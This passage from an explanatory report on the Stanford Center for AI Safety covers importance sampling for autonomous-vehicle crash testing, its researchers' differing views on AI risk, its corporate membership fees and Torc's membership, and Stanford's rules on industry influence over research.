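The car that brakes according to the average of four distance measurements crashes about once in 740 simulated runs. To estimate that rate with a typical error of 10 percent, engineers need about 100 crashes and therefore about 74,000 runs. They can do better with importance sampling, a standard statistical method that Mansur Arief used in research shown at the 2025 meeting. They make every measurement 1.5 meters too long on average, so that half the runs end in a crash. Each crash then counts only as much as its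 real probability justifies. If the four errors add up to S meters, its weight is

e^(4.5 − 1.5S)

A crash with S = 6 therefore counts as about 0.011 of a crash. The sum of the weights divided by the number of runs is an unbiased estimate of the true crash rate, and about 340 runs are enough for the same precision. For a real vehicle, engineers don't know in advance which disturbances to make more common, so Kochenderfer's group uses AI models to help find them.

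Eddy has a similarly practical outlook. He ranks an AI takeover very low among possible worries, but he told Pargament that it was helpful for someone to think about it. He favored regulating particular high-risk uses and thought that broad rules written too early would mainly help large companies, which can afford to comply.

Barrett gives catastrophic risk more weight. In an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology and has sponsored the center, he wrote that existential risk is among the center's concerns. He was answering a question about why he cared about existential safety, so his reply does not show how highly the center ranks the subject. He expected techniques for taking complex AI systems apart and explaining their behavior to be crucial for reducing that risk. Existential risk is a central concern for Luby and Edwards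 as co-directors of SERI.

These views can support much of the same research, since a method for finding failures is useful whether the failure is a crash or something worse. They differ more on how to deploy AI. Kochenderfer recommends "baby steps", as in aviation, where engineers begin with a limited deployment, learn from what goes wrong and expand gradually. This works if the early failures are small enough to recover from. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it, so people who consider one likely have reason to demand much stronger evidence of safety before deployment.

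## Corporate membership: fees, benefits and Stanford's rules

Companies join the Stanford Center for AI Safety by paying a yearly fee to its industrial affiliates program. The center replaced its membership tiers sometime between 2024 and February 2026. The change probably came after June 2025, when the self-driving truck company Torc joined, because the center still lists Torc as a "core" member and only the old terms had that tier.

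| Terms | Tier | Fee per year | Cost over three years | Visiting scholar | Part in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and earlier | Associate | $100,000 | $300,000 | Extra fee in the older terms, not offered in 2024 | None listed |
| 2024 and earlier | Core | $300,000 | $900,000 | Included | Helps define a flagship project; seat on the board of advisors |
| 2026 | Supporter | $50,000 | $150,000 | Not offered | None listed |
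| 2026 | Associate | $150,000 | $450,000 | $75,000 extra | One research theme |
| 2026 | Strategic | $300,000 | $900,000 | $75,000 extra | Two research themes; work with several research groups |

The center used to expect core members to stay for at least three years. It now asks all members to stay for three years, though they renew annually. A company can also send an employee to work with Stanford researchers as a visiting scholar. *Industry Affiliates Program*, the center's web page for companies, lists the price as $75,000 without specifying whether it is charged annually or once. Over three years, a strategic member with a visiting scholar would pay $1,125,000 if the charge is annual and $975,000 if it is a single payment.

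The top fee has stayed the same, but it no longer covers the scholar. The lowest fee has been halved, though it also buys less. Supporters get invitations to the annual meeting, a speaker series and online talks, a discount on some executive courses, and logo placement. They get no help with recruiting, whereas the old $100,000 associates received a book of students' résumés. A company that wants to recruit through the program must now pay at least $150,000.

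Fees for Stanford's other corporate membership programs ranged from $15,000 a year in statistics to $500,000 for the top tier at a computing laboratory, according to The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019). The university's general AI program charged $200,000 and also expected a three-year commitment.

### The board of advisors and other lost benefits

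The terms no longer include research retreats twice a year, a Slack channel, faculty visits to the company or the seat on the board of advisors. Scheduled meetings with faculty, once or twice a year depending on the tier, may have replaced the visits. The new benefits also include more publicity, such as "keynote recognition" for strategic members at the annual meeting.

No public record names a member of the board of advisors or mentions a meeting, so the board may have been offered but never formed. Such a seat can give a company influence over research. In 2019, according to The Stanford Daily, companies paying $250,000 a year to Stanford's Natural Gas Initiative had permanent seats on a board that helped set research priorities.

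The center has not explained why it dropped the board. Stanford was reviewing these arrangements at the time, after students objected to research money from fossil fuel companies. A 2024 review of the affiliates programs in the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability found that one program called its advisory board a "governing board", although it had no authority to govern. The reviewers wanted programs to make clear that advisory boards could only make suggestions. The center may have acted on similar advice, or it may have dropped the board because nobody used it.

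### Members and sponsors in February 2026

The Stanford Center for AI Safety lists three corporate members in its 2026 brochure. Torc and the consulting company Accenture are core members, and NRI, which the center does not spell out, is an associate member. If all three pay the listed fees, the program brings in $700,000 to $750,000 a year, depending on which associate fee NRI pays. The university takes 8 percent of membership fees, according to Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliate Programs FAQs*. The remainder would be roughly $30,000 for each of the center's 22 professors, which is too little to pay for a research group.

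The center also lists sponsors outside the membership program. Two are federal: DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation. The others are Ford, Siemens, IBM, GE Global Research, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder. The brochure gives no amounts or dates for any of them, but three grant records fill in part of the picture:

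- The Future of Life Institute's *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* (2023) records $250,000 for Dorsa Sadigh's research on how robots can learn the differing preferences of the people around them. The year is when the institute posted the record, and the award may be older.
- Open Philanthropy recommended $153,820 for research on AI alignment by Clark Barrett and the student Scott Viteri, in an undated record.
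- Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar* records $6,500 in January 2020 for the travel costs of experts speaking at a seminar led by Sadigh.

The grants total $410,320, and all three records list professors or their projects but not the center. A "sponsor" in the brochure may therefore have paid for one member's research without giving money to the center itself.

### Torc's membership

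Torc, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, announced its membership on 17 June 2025. It planned to begin selling self-driving trucks for long-haul routes in the United States in 2027. Torc said membership would let it sponsor and co-author research and see findings "as they happen". Duncan Eddy, speaking for the center, said working with members let researchers apply their methods to real problems, and that the work with Torc would include making automated driving safer and more reliable.

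The announcement is vague about the research, but Jerry Lopez, Torc's senior director of safety assurance, was more specific in *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* (2025), an article in the trucking trade publication FleetOwner. He named uncertainty as the problem. A truck's machine learning models estimate what is around it and what will happen next, and those estimates can be wrong in ways engineers did not foresee. Lopez said every company in the industry had this problem, so it is a natural subject for a program whose results are open to competitors.

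One method that interested Torc is out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike a model's training data. Torc trains its models on millions of images, but a truck may still encounter something unfamiliar, such as a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. Stanford researchers use a large language model to compare images from the road with images from the training set and assess whether the training set covers what the truck encountered. If it does not, engineers can add similar images and retrain Torc's model. Lopez said Torc was already using this approach to check its training data, and credited Marco Pavone with leading research on the subject. As Lopez described it, the check depends on images that trucks have already recorded, so it cannot reveal a gap that no truck has encountered.

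Torc also uses adaptive stress testing, the method from Mykel Kochenderfer's laboratory, to check whether its trucks can still plan a safe path in fog, in dust or with a blocked camera.

### Who decides how a member's money is spent

Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (1982, last revised in February 2019) contains the rules for corporate membership. Membership fees are unrestricted income, and the faculty who manage the program decide how to spend them on research and administration. Companies may make suggestions, but "the faculty selects research topics and participants, and directs program research". Each program must have a faculty director who is responsible for its spending. The center does not say which of its professors has this role.

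Torc could suggest that its $300,000 pay for Pavone's work on unfamiliar images, but Stanford University's *Guidelines* say that programs pool their income and that no company may direct it to a particular professor. The faculty could still choose to spend some of the pool in Pavone's laboratory, provided that Torc received no work plan or promised product in return. Torc could also pay extra and ask for that money to support Pavone's research, but the program director would still decide, and the results would be public.

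If Torc wanted a specific project done, it would need a sponsored research agreement instead. These agreements usually have a company pay one professor's laboratory for a defined project with a budget and an end date. The company covers the full cost and typically gets an option to license any resulting inventions. An affiliates program membership cannot include special rights to intellectual property.

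The center's marketing is in tension with these rules. In its 2026 brochure, the center offers companies "direct influence on research direction" and says strategic members work with faculty to define flagship projects that address the company's most pressing problems. A company can help define a project without breaking the policy if professors remain free to refuse. But a project built around one company's needs is close to what the guidelines reserve for sponsored research.

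The older terms went further in offering core members a part in "the leadership of the Center", but they also said that faculty were free to choose their topics and methods. The brochure omits that assurance and only refers readers to Stanford's policies. Those policies would probably prevail in a dispute, because the university drafts the membership agreements, makes them largely non-negotiable and requires a dean's signature.

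The brochure is clearer about openness. Results from members' money go to all members and the public, as the policy requires. Torc's access to findings "as they happen" can be consistent with this if the company's engineers hear about research while helping with it, but not if Torc receives finished results before others do. The policy requires programs to share results with members and non-members alike in a timely way. Even a talk professors give at a member's offices must be available to the public.

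The center also promises to release software under open-source licenses, a promise Stanford allows in membership terms only with special approval. The 2024 terms gave the MIT and BSD licenses as examples. Both let anyone reuse the code, including in commercial products, so Torc's competitors could use the same testing tools without paying. The brochure's promise covers only "any software released", so researchers don't have to release everything they write. Since the results are free, members mainly pay for contact with researchers, access to students and a chance to make suggestions.

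### The case for company money and the concern about influence

The 2024 review at the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability makes a practical case for affiliates programs. Most of the programs' money supports graduate students and postdocs, often when a research grant runs out before a student finishes a doctorate. Program directors told the reviewers that the money let them start work at once instead of waiting months for a decision on a proposal. Lynn Orr, a reviewer who had once run such a program, said the money could support an idea that seemed "a little too crazy for a proposal".

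The reviewers found that the school's 18 programs largely followed university rules, and another reviewer, Brooke Groves-Anderson, said companies were not setting the programs' direction. Groves-Anderson directs the university office for relations with companies and foundations, so this is an insider's judgment. The reviewers did not examine any program in the School of Engineering, where the center is.

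A university committee was more critical of affiliates programs. In *Report of the Committee on Funding for Energy Research and Education*, Brest, Satz and colleagues (2024) concluded that the programs "have operated without sufficient university oversight" and needed better safeguards for scientific independence. Their mandate was fossil fuel funding, but they included technology companies among the possible sources of pressure and said their recommendation had implications for every program, of which Stanford University (2024) counted 77. That September, Stanford University (2024) announced that, after the report, the deans of research and engineering had commissioned a review of the programs that the Doerr School had not covered.

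John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies research practices, told The Stanford Daily that company funding can distort research agendas "even subconsciously". He cited evidence that company-sponsored studies are three times as likely to reach conclusions that favor industry, but he opposed banning affiliates programs and called for clear rules on funding. Rob Reich, who has since joined the center's faculty, said in the same article that outsiders should be able to see what conditions come with the money.

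In AI safety, company fees are most likely to affect which questions researchers choose. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, reports that companies' own AI research concentrates more on work done before deployment, such as alignment and testing, than on problems that appear in use, such as bias. A center that relied on company fees could drift the same way even if its professors remained free to choose their research. Technology companies also generate and hold the data that scientists need to study their products, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out. A researcher who wanted to know how often Torc's trucks misread a road sign, for example, would probably need Torc's cooperation.

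There is no sign that Torc changed the center's agenda. Kochenderfer's group had worked on adaptive stress testing for years before the company joined, so Torc seems to have chosen a center that was already studying its problem. Its fee may still have helped that work grow faster than research with less obvious value to a truck company, such as work on fairness. Outsiders cannot check, because the center does not publish how it divides the money. By contrast, the Doerr School began posting its programs' members and funding in January 2024, and has also described the projects the money supported.
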